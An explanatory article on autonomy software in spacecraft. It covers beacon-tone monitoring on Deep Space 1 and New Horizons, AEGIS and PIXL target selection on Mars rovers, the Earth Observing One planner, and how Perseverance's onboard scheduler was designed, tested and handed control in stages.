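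Other false alarms were due more to the method. Temperatures fell below their limits as the probe moved away from the Sun. When the probe turned to photograph asteroids, power and temperature readings left their usual range, which the engineers responsible for those systems said was normal. In September the team extended the limits for manoeuvres to cover these turns. That removes false alarms, but a real fault that causes similar readings during a turn may now go unnoticed.

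Some alarms that looked false turned out to be real. The software sampled the sensors once a second, far more often than the telemetry did, and caught brief peaks that ground controllers had never seen. The probe's fault protection had recorded the same peaks.

ELMER monitored only ten temperature sensors because memory was limited. It raised three alarms during the main mission. Two were false alarms caused by the spacecraft turning to photograph asteroids, and DeCoste and colleagues had not explained the third when they wrote their report.

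The paper gives no count of missed alarms, which are harder to find than false alarms because they leave no record and are noticed only if someone discovers the fault another way. It describes the alarm checks as much less sophisticated than those of the fault protection software, which could combine several measurements before diagnosing a fault. The operators did not rely on the summaries to determine the probe's condition.

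The project nevertheless wanted beacons for its extended mission, mainly to save money. DeCoste and colleagues estimated that tones could cut antenna time from 48 hours to 18 every four weeks, saving $18,248. With tones, operators could also learn sooner that the ion engine had shut down. With one telemetry session a week, the engine could be off for up to a week before anyone knew, and the probe had only a few weeks of thrust to spare.

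Deep Space 1's star tracker, which determined the probe's orientation, failed on November 11, 1999, between scheduled communication sessions. Fault protection switched the tracker off and on twice, then put the probe into a safe state. An urgent tone was meant for this kind of event, but it would not have helped engineers find the cause. In *The Deep Space 1 Extended Mission*, Rayman and Varghese (2001) write that the slow link and infrequent antenna time severely hampered the initial analysis, because engineers needed a large volume of data to diagnose the failure.

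### New Horizons in hibernation

New Horizons, launched in January 2006, was the first mission to routinely use hibernation and beacon tones, according to SpaceNews. In hibernation, the probe spins slowly to stay stable without thrusters. Most of its electronics are off, but the main computer, radio, and power and temperature controls stay on. Hibernation reduces wear on the equipment and frees the operators to plan the next flyby.

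The computer on New Horizons checks the probe's health against a set of rules. When a rule detects a fault, the software can run commands to correct it, send a beacon tone or put the probe into a safe state. *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Fountain, Kusnierkiewicz and colleagues, 2007) reports 126 rules at launch, and a later paper with the same title (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports about 170.

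New Horizons has seven beacon tones, from green to various shades of red, principal investigator Stern (2017) explains in *No Sleeping Back on Earth!*. In public, the team simply describes them as green if all is well and red if the probe needs help. During the first hibernation, a two-week trial in 2007, the Deep Space Network checked for a tone twice a week (Lakdawalla, 2007), and later it checked weekly. By late 2014 the probe had spent 1,873 days, or about 268 weeks, in hibernation, according to the Southwest Research Institute, which leads the mission's science. Stern recalls only a handful of red beacons. Bowman (2023), in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, counts six red beacons and four safe modes that the team recovered from on the way to Pluto.

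The team has sometimes added fuller reports, as in the 2017 hibernation, when the probe also sent health data about once a month. The hibernation of 2025 and 2026 relied more heavily on the beacon. It began on August 7, 2025, with updated fault protection software, and NASA (2025) said that the wake-up date would depend on the budget. On June 23, 2026, controllers confirmed that the probe had woken on commands stored the previous July. The hibernation had lasted 321 days, 48 more than the previous record, and every weekly beacon had been green. NASA (2026) writes that operators do not send commands or retrieve data during hibernation, so the stored health data began to come down only after the probe had woken. Three instruments collected measurements throughout the hibernation.

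### How long a fault can wait

A beacon that sends one of four tones carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, and one that sends one of seven carries at most about 2.8. The 46 or so beacons of the long hibernation therefore carried at most 130 bits in total, about the same as 16 characters of plain text.

With one beacon a week, and a fault equally likely at any moment, the next beacon comes 3.5 days after the fault on average and seven days at most. The signal then has to travel to Earth, which took 8 hours 52 minutes in June 2026, so operators would learn of the fault after about 3 days 21 hours on average and 7 days 9 hours at worst. A command sent immediately would take almost nine more hours to reach the probe. Checking twice a week would halve the average wait for a beacon to 1.75 days but double the antenna time.

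These figures apply only to faults that the onboard rules detect. Operators can't discover other faults until fuller telemetry arrives. The average wait is about 15 days if that telemetry comes once a month, and about 160 days if it comes only at the end of a 321-day hibernation.

### What a green tone can miss

The main weakness of beacon monitoring is that the spacecraft itself determines what engineers learn about its condition. A green tone means that no onboard rule has detected a fault, and engineers write those rules for the faults they expect. Their forecasts can be far off. Hersman and colleagues report that New Horizons' computers have reset about once a year, ten times as often as the team predicted before launch.

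Deep Space 1's software was once wrong about the spacecraft's state. By July 2000 the probe was using its science camera to track a reference star because its star tracker had failed. On July 16, apparently because of high solar activity, the camera images contained too many false stars and the software lost the real one. The spacecraft drifted until the software found another star that met its criteria, lost that too, and found yet another. Rayman and Varghese write that when the probe turned towards Earth for its session on July 18, the software still treated its position as correct. The antenna happened to point close enough to Earth for contact, and the operators soon noticed the error. A beacon tone based on the software's own assessment would presumably have been nominal throughout.

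One precaution is to treat silence as an alarm. This catches a dead transmitter or a mispointed antenna, but not a faulty spacecraft that keeps sending the green tone. It also causes false alarms when the trouble is on Earth, such as the high winds that repeatedly stopped the receiving antenna during one of the Deep Space 1 tests. The precaution works only if a healthy spacecraft always transmits. For SIRTF, a planned infrared space telescope, engineers proposed having the telescope signal only if it had a problem. DeCoste and colleagues point out that silence could then mean either that the telescope was fine or that it couldn't transmit.

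A check that runs outside the main computer can detect when that computer has stopped. On New Horizons, software monitors a regular "heartbeat" signal from the main computer, and the loss of this signal triggered the switch to the backup computer in July 2015. This kind of check can miss a computer that is working from a wrong measurement, because the computer can still send its heartbeat on time.

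Operators can also schedule full downlinks regardless of the tone. These let people look for slow changes and for faults that no rule covers, but they reveal nothing between sessions, and frequent sessions use up the antenna time that the beacon was supposed to save. If the downlink is a summary, it may have the same gaps as the alarms. DeCoste and colleagues recommend that summary software use the same tests as fault protection, so that the detailed records cover the faults that fault protection acts on. But a fault that those tests miss then leaves no detailed record either. It may show up in the regular snapshots, unless it comes and goes between two of them.

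The spacecraft can store more data than it sends and let operators request it later. DeCoste and colleagues proposed such an onboard archive because the missions then planned to Europa and Pluto were expected to send home only about 5% of their engineering data. Memory is limited too, so software would again have to select what to store, and the archive would be lost if the spacecraft were. The archive is also useful only once somebody suspects a problem. At New Horizons' present distance, operators would wait nearly 18 hours for the answer to a request.

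## Mars rovers that choose their own science targets

Since 2016, a program called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) has let Mars rovers pick rocks and measure them with a laser in the hours after a drive, while they wait for new instructions. Its choices affect what scientists learn about Mars, whereas the beacon software on New Horizons selects what to report about the spacecraft itself.

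JPL developed the AEGIS software and first ran it in 2010 on the rover Opportunity, where it chose subjects for a camera. On Curiosity, it aims ChemCam, an instrument that vaporises specks of rock up to seven metres away with a laser and identifies the elements from the light they give off. The laser spot is usually less than a millimetre across, so the aim must be precise. Before AEGIS, operators sometimes had Curiosity fire at a preset angle after a drive, which they called blind targeting. About half of those shots hit soil, according to JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017). Perseverance has used AEGIS since 2022 with a newer instrument, SuperCam.

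### From picture to laser shot

Operators decide beforehand where to point the camera, what kind of rock to look for, how many targets to measure and which measurements to make. AEGIS then chooses the rocks from those within range of the rover's laser at its current position.

Target selection starts with a stereo image from the navigation cameras. An algorithm called Rockster, which Estlin, Gaines and colleagues describe in *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*, then searches the image for rocks. Rockster finds places where the brightness changes sharply and links them into lines. Many of these lines aren't useful, because the horizon and the texture of a rock's surface also produce sharp edges. Rockster therefore breaks the lines into gently curving pieces, joins pieces whose ends are close together, and fills in the background to leave closed outlines. Most of these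 outlines belong to rocks, though a small crater can produce one too. Because a false detection wastes a measurement, the team normally sets Rockster to accept fewer outlines, so it misses some real rocks.

AEGIS next calculates the properties of each outlined area. Brightness is the average value of its pixels. The software measures size in several ways, including by finding the largest circle that fits inside the outline. It fits an ellipse to see how elongated the rock is, and divides the square of the perimeter by the area to see how rugged it is. The stereo picture gives the distance. Filters then remove targets that are too small, too far away or otherwise unsuitable.

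The software gives each remaining target a score f:

f = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + … + βₙαₙxₙ

Each x is a property, such as brightness. Scientists set α to +1 if they want a high value and −1 if they want a low one, and choose a weight β between 0 and 1 for its importance. Suppose they want bright, large rocks and give brightness a weight of 1 and size a weight of 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pale pebble has a brightness of 0.8 and a size of 0.2, so it scores 0.9. A grey boulder with a brightness of 0.5 and a size of 0.7 scores 0.85, so the pebble ranks first. If the scientists raise the weight for size to 1, the boulder ranks first, with 1.2 to the pebble's 1.0. The search, filter and ranking settings together are called a scene profile, which the team can change with every set of commands.

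Finally, AEGIS attaches a coordinate frame to the selected target, and the rover points the instrument at it. On July 14, 2016, Curiosity drove 13 metres and took a source image a few minutes later. The profile specified bright outcrop (rock still in its original place) because the darker rocks in that area tended to be loose. JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* reports that ChemCam had fired at a grid of nine points on the chosen rock within 30 minutes of the image.

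The method is simple mostly because the rovers' computer is limited. The processor runs at 133 MHz, and AEGIS has to stay below 16 megabytes of memory so that it does not disturb other programs. A full run takes between 150 and 450 seconds, and the time increases almost linearly with the number of targets Rockster finds. On a desktop computer, Estlin and colleagues processed a typical image in less than a second.

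AEGIS can also correct the aim at a target that scientists have already chosen. The direction of the rover's mast is uncertain by about 2 milliradians, or 6 millimetres at three metres, and many of the mineral veins that interest geologists are less than 5 millimetres wide. The software finds the vein in a close-up picture and adjusts the pointing, which takes about 95 seconds. The team calls this mode "pointing insurance" and used it only twice in the first year.

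### What stops a bad shot

Sunlight entering SuperCam's telescope can damage the instrument. SuperCam's laser must not hit the rover, because it leaves small pits even in the titanium calibration target.

While choosing targets, AEGIS excludes any that are too close to the direction of the Sun or would put the rover in the path of the beam. It checks the beam's path against the current positions of the arm and suspension. The rover's ordinary flight software then independently checks every command, whether it comes from AEGIS or a person. It blocks commands to point SuperCam near the Sun unless the focus is in a safe position, and commands to move the focus while the instrument points there. It also blocks firing if the beam would cross the rover or a safety margin around it.

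When the rover's protections reject a command, the hardware stays safe but the measurement is lost, so AEGIS also has its own checks. According to JPL, no AEGIS command on Perseverance has ever triggered the rover's protections. This is good evidence that AEGIS's checks work, but it doesn't show whether the rover's protections would stop a bad AEGIS command, because they have not yet had to block one.

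A target that was safe when AEGIS selected it may become unsafe before the measurement. Driving changes the target's direction from the rover, and the arm may move between the laser and the rock. Perseverance checks again just before the measurement and cancels it if the arm or wheels have moved since the selection. Operators try to avoid these conflicts when planning the day's activities, because cancelling a target means losing an observation.

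Nobody on Earth approves AEGIS's choice of target. When Mars is far away, sending a picture of the chosen rock to Earth and getting a veto back would take longer than the whole process did on that July day. Operators control AEGIS through the profile, the limits and the decision to include it in the plan. They also extended its authority gradually. Francis and Estlin (2018), in *Automating Science on Mars*, describe several months of trials on Curiosity in which AEGIS at first only processed images and selected targets. Later it could point the instrument, and in the last trials it could fire the laser.

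JPL has published source images with every outline drawn in: blue for targets the filters rejected, red for those they kept, green for the top-ranked target and orange for the runner-up. Images like these let the team check afterwards whether Rockster failed to detect a good rock or the ranking placed it too low.

### What "preferred" means

*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that during AEGIS's first year on Curiosity, the system selected the most desired material more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without intelligent targeting. JPL's corresponding figures for the first four years are more than 86% and less than 20%. JPL also reports that AEGIS hit rock of some kind more than 90% of the time over those four years, compared with less than 40% expected from blind targeting.

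The broader figure mostly tests whether Rockster can tell rock from soil. The narrower one also tests the ranking, because the rock has to be of the kind the scientists wanted. Neither measures whether a geologist would have picked the same rock from the same picture, or whether the measurement turned out to be useful. The group that developed and deployed the software published the score, using the scientists' definition of what they preferred. The count is still credible, since light outcrop is fairly easy to recognise in a picture. However, the software was compared with an estimate of what pointing at a fixed angle would have hit, which is easy to beat. A harder test would show scientists the source images without the software's choice and count how often they picked the same target.

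Other results also suggest that the measurements were useful. One rock AEGIS picked had the highest chlorine concentration ChemCam had measured, and the team followed up on it. On Perseverance, an AEGIS target on sol 910 gave the first detection at Jezero crater of silica-rich material from an ancient hydrothermal system. In another case, SuperCam data from an AEGIS target showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, so the team moved on without using a sampling cycle. The software's choice of rock can influence a much larger decision by people, and an atypical rock could mislead them.

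AEGIS has increased the number of measurements. After AEGIS's introduction, ChemCam's average rose from 255 to 311 laser shots per sol. JPL calls this a 25% increase, though these figures give 22%. By May 11, 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance.

AEGIS matters most when the rover has to cover ground quickly. During the 83 sols in which Perseverance drove 2.44 kilometres from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel, the team included AEGIS in 45 of its 48 plans. SuperCam measured 112 targets with its laser, half chosen by people and half by AEGIS. In 12 of the plans, AEGIS chose every target. Driving left people less time to select targets, and AEGIS worked mainly in the hours after a drive, when people could not select them, so the even split does not mean that the two were equally good at choosing.

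### Low sun and bare soil

The default profile on Perseverance favours light-toned outcrop, because outcrop there is usually lighter than the regolith, the loose material around it. If there is no outcrop, AEGIS commonly picks a loose rock. If the loose rocks are few, small, dark or in shadow, it may pick a patch of pale regolith between them that Rockster has outlined. Francis and colleagues write that this happens in a small minority of cases and seems more common on rough-textured ground, perhaps because Rockster has more edges to join up there. The scientists still get a usable measurement of regolith, which they sometimes want anyway.

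AEGIS sometimes finds no suitable target. After one autonomous drive, Perseverance stopped on a slope with its camera facing west and tilted upwards, so the Sun was in the picture. Rockster found very few targets, and the filters rejected them all because the distance estimates were poor. The rover took no measurement, and on later sols the operators pointed the camera away from the west.

These failures do little harm, but bias in the choice of targets is harder to notice. Brightness depends on shadows and the angle of the Sun as well as on the rock, and a profile that selects for bright rock will overrepresent it in the survey. Scientists can account for this if they know which profile was in use and which targets AEGIS chose.

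### PIXL: measuring one spot for longer

Perseverance also carries PIXL, an X-ray spectrometer at the end of its arm. PIXL's software can choose which points to measure for longer, but not where to measure. A typical scan covers 5 by 7 millimetres of rock in 2,337 steps and takes about 10 hours, usually overnight. The instrument spends 10 seconds on each point, which is too short to detect the faintest signals, but spending 40 seconds on every point would take far too long.

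Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover*, describe the solution. After each point, the software reduces the X-ray spectrum to 22 numbers, each representing the strength of the signal in one band of energies. It compares this list, ψ, with a list of weights, w, for each kind of mineral:

w·ψ / (|w| |ψ|) > β

The dot product w·ψ multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. If the left-hand side exceeds the threshold β, which is zero for the rules the team derived by machine learning, PIXL measures the point for another 30 seconds. This brings the total to 40 seconds, four times the usual, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio because the ratio grows with the square root of the measuring time. A typical scan allows up to 45 of these "long dwells", which add at most 22.5 minutes, to stay within its allotted time and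 power.

The team found the weights using earlier scans in which analysts on Earth had worked out the composition of every point. It labelled each point +1 or −1 depending on whether the point contained more than a set percentage of the compound, and had a program find weights that separated the two groups. It then tested the rules on 12 later scans.

| Rule | Points above the set percentage | Of these, points the rule caught | Long dwells on points below it |
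|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 128 | 126 (98.4%) | 19 |
| Phosphorus | 58 | 54 (93.1%) | 22 |
| Titanium | 29 | 25 (86.2%) | 31 |
| Carbonates | 556 | 68 (12.2%) | 85 |

Lawson and colleagues give false positive rates below 0.7% for every rule, but the rates are this low because each scan contains thousands of points without the mineral. More than half the long dwells for titanium and carbonates went to points below the set percentage. Some false positives still contained the compound, since the rules respond to the proportions of a spectrum, not to how much is present. Others were mistakes, as when a side effect of strong calcium fell in the phosphorus band.

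Carbonates are hard to identify because PIXL cannot detect the X-rays from carbon. Scientists on Earth infer them partly by comparing the signals from the instrument's two detectors, but the onboard software adds the signals together, so it cannot make this comparison.

The software uses its budget of long dwells in the order it scans the points, so it can run out before it reaches the most valuable ones. On sol 865 it had used all 45 long dwells by point 1,254. Three points with unusually high zirconium, a sign of the rare mineral zircon, came later, at 1,277, 1,526 and 2,044. Simulations show that the zirconium rule would have flagged all three. The software used up its budget in 10 of the 12 scans, so the risk of missing later points was common. Reserving some long dwells for the rarest minerals would reduce that risk but would leave some unused in other scans.

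The scientific gain was modest. Longer measurements ruled out traces of zinc, yttrium and other elements that had seemed to be present in some minerals and could have misled the scientists. They revealed no new trace elements of interest and made no difference for carbonates. But spending the same 22.5 minutes on ordinary measurements would have added only 135 points, enlarging the scan by about 6%.

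PIXL reports that it made a long dwell but not which rule caused it. To find out, the team runs the returned spectra through a copy of the flight software on Earth, testing one rule at a time. This works because the copy reproduces the onboard decisions exactly.

### Earth Observing One: changing the plan after a discovery

Neither AEGIS nor PIXL changes what the rover does for the rest of the day, but the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, software on NASA's Earth Observing One satellite, could rearrange the satellite's schedule. It looked for events such as eruptions and floods in the satellite's images and scheduled new observations of them. Even in Earth orbit, the satellite had only about five 10-minute contacts a day, according to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*.

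The satellite typically started with a list of targets, such as Mount Etna, sent from the ground. After taking an image, it counted the hot pixels in the infrared and compared the number with that from an earlier image. If there was fresh lava, it kept the image and could schedule another at the next opportunity; otherwise it could discard the image and move to the next target. Other programs recognised floodwater, ice and cloud, mostly by comparing a few spectral bands with fixed thresholds.

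The planner, CASPER, added the new observation by repairing the existing plan, whereas Remote Agent had drawn up each plan as a whole. CASPER inserted the new activity, checked for conflicts with power, storage or pointing, and changed the plan until none remained. This took tens of minutes on the satellite's slow processor. An executive like Remote Agent's then turned the plan into commands and checked each one. The reaction time fell from days to hours.

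The planner could choose only among observations that people had prepared. Ground software calculated when the satellite would pass over each target and sent up the results as a table, and the options for follow-up images had to be on board before the satellite took the first image.

Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, explain how the team tried to make the software safe. Specialists listed the ways it could harm the satellite, and the engineers added every safeguard they could build with reasonable effort, at several levels. For two of the dangers, these were:

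| Level | Instrument left on too long | Instrument exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Check the satellite's orientation while the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedules "on" and "off" together, within the limit | Schedules turns only when the covers are closed |
| Executive | Sends "off" if the limit has passed | Blocks a turn if the covers are open |
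| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite in a safe state |

A software bridge between the executive and the flight software could block all commands from the autonomy software or shut it down. The autonomy software also ran on the data recorder's processor, not on the satellite's main computer.

By July 2005 there had been about 25 anomalies, and the satellite lost an image in four of them. The most common cause was a mistake in the planner's and executive's models of the satellite. The engineers had no accurate replica to test on, and a misunderstanding about the hardware could end up in both models.

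In July 2004 the executive did not start a scheduled downlink. Its model required the transmitter's voltage and current to be at the right level before the transmitter was switched on, but those readings were valid only once it was on. The ground simulator had always shown the "on" values, so nobody had noticed the error. Operators started the downlink manually. No data were lost, because the executive's rules allowed it to clear images from the recorder only after a successful downlink, and it had kept them.

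The following January, a problem began when the operators made an unscheduled contact with the satellite and switched its transmitter on themselves. The planner's model allowed the transmitter to go from off to on, but not from on to on, so the planner treated the next planned contact as impossible and deleted it. The operators switched the transmitter off again at the end of their session, but the planner did not restore the contact because too little time remained before it was due.

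In both cases, the engineers fixed the problem by removing the rule from the model. They had also left out several of the executive's checks on urgent commands, because data about the satellite's state did not arrive quickly enough for them. JPL acknowledges that the executive then sent these commands much as an ordinary command sequence would. Some commands therefore went through fewer layers of checks than the design described, though the flight software's own protection remained.

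The experiment became the satellite's main operating system within about a year and ran until the mission ended in 2017. JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* reports about 3 million commands and says that automated planning on the ground and on board controlled everything except manoeuvres such as orbit burns. The mission's annual cost fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million between 2005 and 2006, and JPL attributes about half the saving to the software.

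The satellite's long record is much stronger evidence for automated scheduling than for automated discovery. The satellite took 67,104 images in all, but most did not involve a discovery on board. By JPL's count, it ran science scenarios 1,470 times and detected the target in 257 of those runs.

The early figures for scientific return need similar caution. JPL reported that the software had increased the scientific return per unit of downlink more than a hundredfold, because it had reduced 97,350 megabytes of images of volcanoes, ice and floods to 837. That ratio measures the reduction in data, which equals the gain in science only if the unsent data had no scientific value. In the first tests of the cloud detector, the team had the satellite simulate deleting cloudy images but still send them, so that people could check its decisions. Once a satellite actually deletes images, nobody can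 rerun the analysis as the PIXL team does, and a missed eruption, like a missed alarm on Deep Space 1, leaves no record.

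## The planner that schedules Perseverance's day

A Mars rover's day is hard to predict. Its motors must warm up before they move, which takes longer on a cold morning, and nobody knows exactly how long a drive will last. Until October 2023, Perseverance's operators allowed for this by scheduling extra time for every activity. A master command sequence fixed when the rover woke, heated its motors, drove, took pictures and slept. If an activity overran, the rover could miss the next one and everything that depended on it, so operators made the time slots long enough to limit this to fewer than one plan in 100.

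The long slots wasted time and energy. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities took, on average, 28% less time than scheduled. At that rate, an activity with a one-hour slot ends after about 43 minutes, and the rover stays awake and idle until the next fixed time. Cautious forecasts also kept work out of the plan. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) quotes a report from Curiosity's sol 1170, when the team left out the disposal of a rock sample and shortened some weather measurements because the predicted battery charge was too low.

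Since October 5, 2023, software aboard Perseverance called the Onboard Planner has scheduled the rover's activities. It is part of a larger system, Simple Planner, which also includes the tools operators on Earth use to write plans. The name is deliberately modest. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team targeted the largest inefficiencies and accepted that the planner would leave some time and energy unused.

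### What operators send

Operators now send a plan file of up to 100 activities. Each has a priority, the hours in which it may run, and estimates of how much time and energy it needs. Mandatory activities are those the team needs done that day, and optional ones run only if enough time and energy are left. Operators can also make one activity depend on another so that, for example, the rover photographs its new location only after the drive has finished.

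The plan also sets a minimum battery charge, sometimes a maximum, and the charge that must remain when the next plan takes over. A separate limit caps the power the rover may draw at any moment. The software can also check data volume, but the team left this function off because it would have brought little benefit.

The planner adds heating and sleep to the schedule. It calculates how long each mechanism must warm up before use and how long the heaters must then stay on, and it can let neighbouring activities share one warm-up. To reduce computation, it treats temperatures as constant within blocks of about ten minutes. It schedules naps throughout the day because the rover uses more power just by being awake than its generator produces.

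### Scheduling without backtracking

The planner schedules activities in order of priority. For each one, it starts with the hours the operators allow and removes the times when the battery would run too low, the power draw would be too high, another activity would be using the same equipment, or an earlier activity would not yet have finished. It then picks a start time from what is left. It does not account for activities it has yet to schedule, and it never moves one it has already placed in that schedule.

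Perseverance's planner does not go back and move an activity it has already placed, which can produce a poor schedule. Suppose a high-priority panorama may run at any time between 10:00 and 14:00, and a lower-priority picture with the same camera must run between 10:00 and 11:00. If the planner puts the panorama at 10:00, the picture no longer fits. Remote Agent's planner would have gone back and tried the panorama at another time. On Perseverance, operators who know how the search works can prevent the problem by giving the picture a higher priority than the panorama or by not allowing the panorama before 11:00.

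The team accepted this weakness because backtracking can take a very long time. Twenty activities with three possible times each can be scheduled in 3²⁰ ways, or about 3.5 billion. A planner that never backtracks checks at most 60 possible times. The planner also has to share the rover's slow processor with about 90 other tasks, some of which keep the rover safe.

The team also worked out in advance how the planner's run time would grow. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, give a formula for the number of steps with n activities and p warm-ups. Its fastest-growing term simplifies to

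[8 + 128(1 + p)³] n³

so doubling the number of activities multiplies this term by eight. The planner therefore considers only a limited number of activities at once. The rest wait in a queue that the team calls the hopper, and enter as others finish. The design called for runs of less than 30 seconds, with 60 seconds as the upper estimate. In the first year on Mars, the average was six seconds, including interruptions by more urgent tasks.

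Reich and Chien also report a proof that the scheduling algorithm always stops. The proof goes through the algorithm part by part and shows that the input limits the work each part can do. For example, a loop over the list of activities must end when the list does. An early component that calculated when heating should start was harder to bound. Because the heating time depends on when heating starts, the component searched for the start time by repeated approximation. The team replaced this search with a table that the planner reads in reverse, from the required finish to the start. This lookup always takes the same short time.

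The proof shows that the search for a schedule will end, but not that the schedule will be good. It also does not cover errors in how programs running at the same time interact, like the one that stopped Remote Agent. The developers of Perseverance's flight software used other methods for such errors, including model checking.

### Small shifts and new schedules

Even six seconds is too long if the software has to start and stop activities on time, so two programs divide the work. Plan makes the schedules, and Plan Controller carries them out and checks about once a second whether anything needs to change.

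Plan Controller can make small changes without a new schedule. If the rover is idle and the next activity meets all its conditions, Plan Controller starts it early. If an activity is due but its motors are still cold, Plan Controller extends the heating and delays the start. If the delay becomes too long, it cancels that start and leaves Plan to find another time.

The planner makes a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, and about once an hour while the rover is awake. It cannot schedule a new activity to start within a short period called the commit window, because the start time might pass before the schedule is ready. The team considered predicting how long each scheduling run would take and adjusting the window to match, but decided the gain did not justify the extra code and testing.

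### A sol in which the drive ends early

The following sol is invented, but it follows the rules the flight software uses.

| Activity | Operators' limits | First schedule | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm the drive motors | Before the drive | 10:30–11:30 | 10:30–11:10 |
| Drive | Start between 11:00 and 12:30 | 11:30–13:30 | 11:10–12:40 |
| Photograph the new location | After the drive, by 15:00 | 13:30–13:50 | 12:40–13:00 |
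| Film dust devils (optional) | Between 12:00 and 15:00 | Does not fit | 13:00–13:20 |
| Sleep | When nothing needs the computer | 13:50–15:20 | 13:20–15:20 |
| Send data to an orbiter | Fixed | 15:30 | 15:30 |

The motors are warm 20 minutes early, so Plan Controller brings the drive forward. The drive then takes 90 minutes instead of two hours. The pictures only had to wait for the drive, so they start immediately. Meanwhile, Plan makes a new schedule because the drive finished early. The rover has used less energy than the operators predicted, so the film now fits without taking the battery below its limit. Afterwards, the rover goes to sleep half an hour earlier than planned.

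The planner could not have moved the contact with the orbiter, started the drive before 11:00 or taken the pictures before the drive ended. It also cannot add activities to the plan or change what an activity does. If the drive had used more energy than expected, the planner would have left out the film. If the drive had overrun its cutoff, the software would have stopped it and run clean-up commands.

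Some of these restrictions come from how the planner works with the rest of the flight software. The planner starts command sequences that people have written, as a master sequence would, rather than operating the wheels or cameras itself. To put the rover to sleep, it sends a request to the same program that handles sleep commands from Earth, and that program checks that the nap will not interfere with a contact. Gaines writes that the protections below the planner are the same ones that guard against human commanding errors. The team also added monitors for the battery's charge and for errors in the plan.

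Operators remove the planner's flexibility where the hardware cannot tolerate it. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, gives the example of a small arm that handles rock samples. Switching the arm's heater on or off puts an extra load on the arm, which can upset the force sensor and even damage the hardware. So during this work, operators keep the rover awake between activities, when the planner would normally let it nap.

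### Testing on 500 sols of old plans

Most of the testing took place in 2022, after Perseverance had worked on Mars for about 500 sols with fixed schedules. Testing this late let the team convert hundreds of real plans into the new format and use the rover's measurements of temperature, battery charge and activity times to make the simulations realistic. Because they now had real data, they dropped a planned series of tests with random variations. That seems reasonable, though the data covered only conditions the rover had already met.

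Whole-day scenarios had been the main test of the planner on Earth Observing One. Reich and Chien argue that these were not enough for a rover, whose activities and surroundings are less predictable than a satellite's. As with Remote Agent, there were also too many possible outcomes to test them all. The team therefore concentrated on functional tests, each targeting one ability of the software, and used scenarios as a supplement.

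One group of tests used a chain of four activities, A to D. In one case, B overran, so C no longer fitted into its permitted hours. If D required C to have finished, the planner dropped D as well. If D required only that C had finished or was no longer on the schedule, D went ahead. Operators can use the second condition to keep activities in order without letting one failure cancel the rest of the day's activities.

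Another test confirmed that the software treats a condition as false if it refers to an activity that is in neither the current plan nor the previous two. This applies even to the condition "X has not been scheduled", which would seem to be true when X does not exist.

The team used four test venues, which contained more and more of the real rover.

| Venue | What is real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
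| Plansim | The planner's software | Developing tests quickly |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Most of the formal tests, at six to eight times real speed |
| Mission System Testbed | Also the flight computer and its electronics | Run times and heating |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Driving, photographing and other complete activities |

Reich and Chien count 182 test cases and 59 problem reports from this campaign. Parjan and Gaines, writing earlier, counted 57 anomalies and identified heating as the source of several critical ones. The team fixed some problems in the software and handled others by giving operators new rules to follow.

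### Handing over control in steps

Between May and July 2023, the planner controlled Perseverance in three trials. The first lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved no mechanisms. The second added sleep, heating and contacts with orbiters, and the third was a full sol of real work. In August the operations team rehearsed the whole process with the test rover on Earth, using the results of one simulated sol to plan the next. Waldram reports that the rehearsal only partly met one objective, which was to keep heating a mechanism while the rover switched from one plan to the next.

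The release in October allowed the planner to move activities earlier or later but not to change their order. A second release in 2024 let it reorder activities within the operators' limits and add optional ones. The team never switched on some other functions the developers had written, such as pausing an activity while the rover communicated with an orbiter, because they weren't useful enough to justify the work of testing them and preparing operators to use them.

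More than 150 people attended a seven-session course with over ten hours of material. For about the first six months, each planning team included an expert on the new software. Scientists worried about losing control of their observations. The team told them that the planner would adjust the times, but scientists would still decide what happened and when it was allowed.

The team also agreed in advance on what would make it go back to fixed schedules. It would reconsider using the planner if planning a single sol kept taking more than eight hours. It also had little tolerance for heating problems on the rover. According to Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, the team would probably return to the old method "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly". The team has not gone back to fixed schedules in normal operations, but the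 rover still uses them in safe mode, during software updates and around solar conjunction.

### Rerunning a decision on Earth

Operators cannot check every schedule the planner might produce. The engineers first considered simulating many possible versions of a sol before sending the plan, but now simulate only the most likely one. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is generally enough because the operators' limits leave few important variations. For instance, cameras mostly work in daylight, and the three instruments on the mast share its heating. The team also avoids plans that branch into entirely different kinds of work, such as drilling a rock instead of making a planned drive.

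Checking the schedules afterwards is therefore important. The planner makes between 5 and 55 schedules a sol, and may revise each one many times before finishing it. A full log would take up too much of the radio link, so the rover instead returns a file called PlanSummary, containing the whole schedule, the state of every activity, and the conditions at the beginning and end.

Engineers can load the starting conditions into a tool called test_gen, which reruns the planner's scheduling code on Earth and this time can record every step. If the planner left out an observation, they can reconstruct its forecasts of energy, power and equipment use and find which limit excluded the observation. As with PIXL, engineers need only give the code the same inputs, whereas reconstructing Remote Agent's decisions depended on a long series of messages arriving intact.

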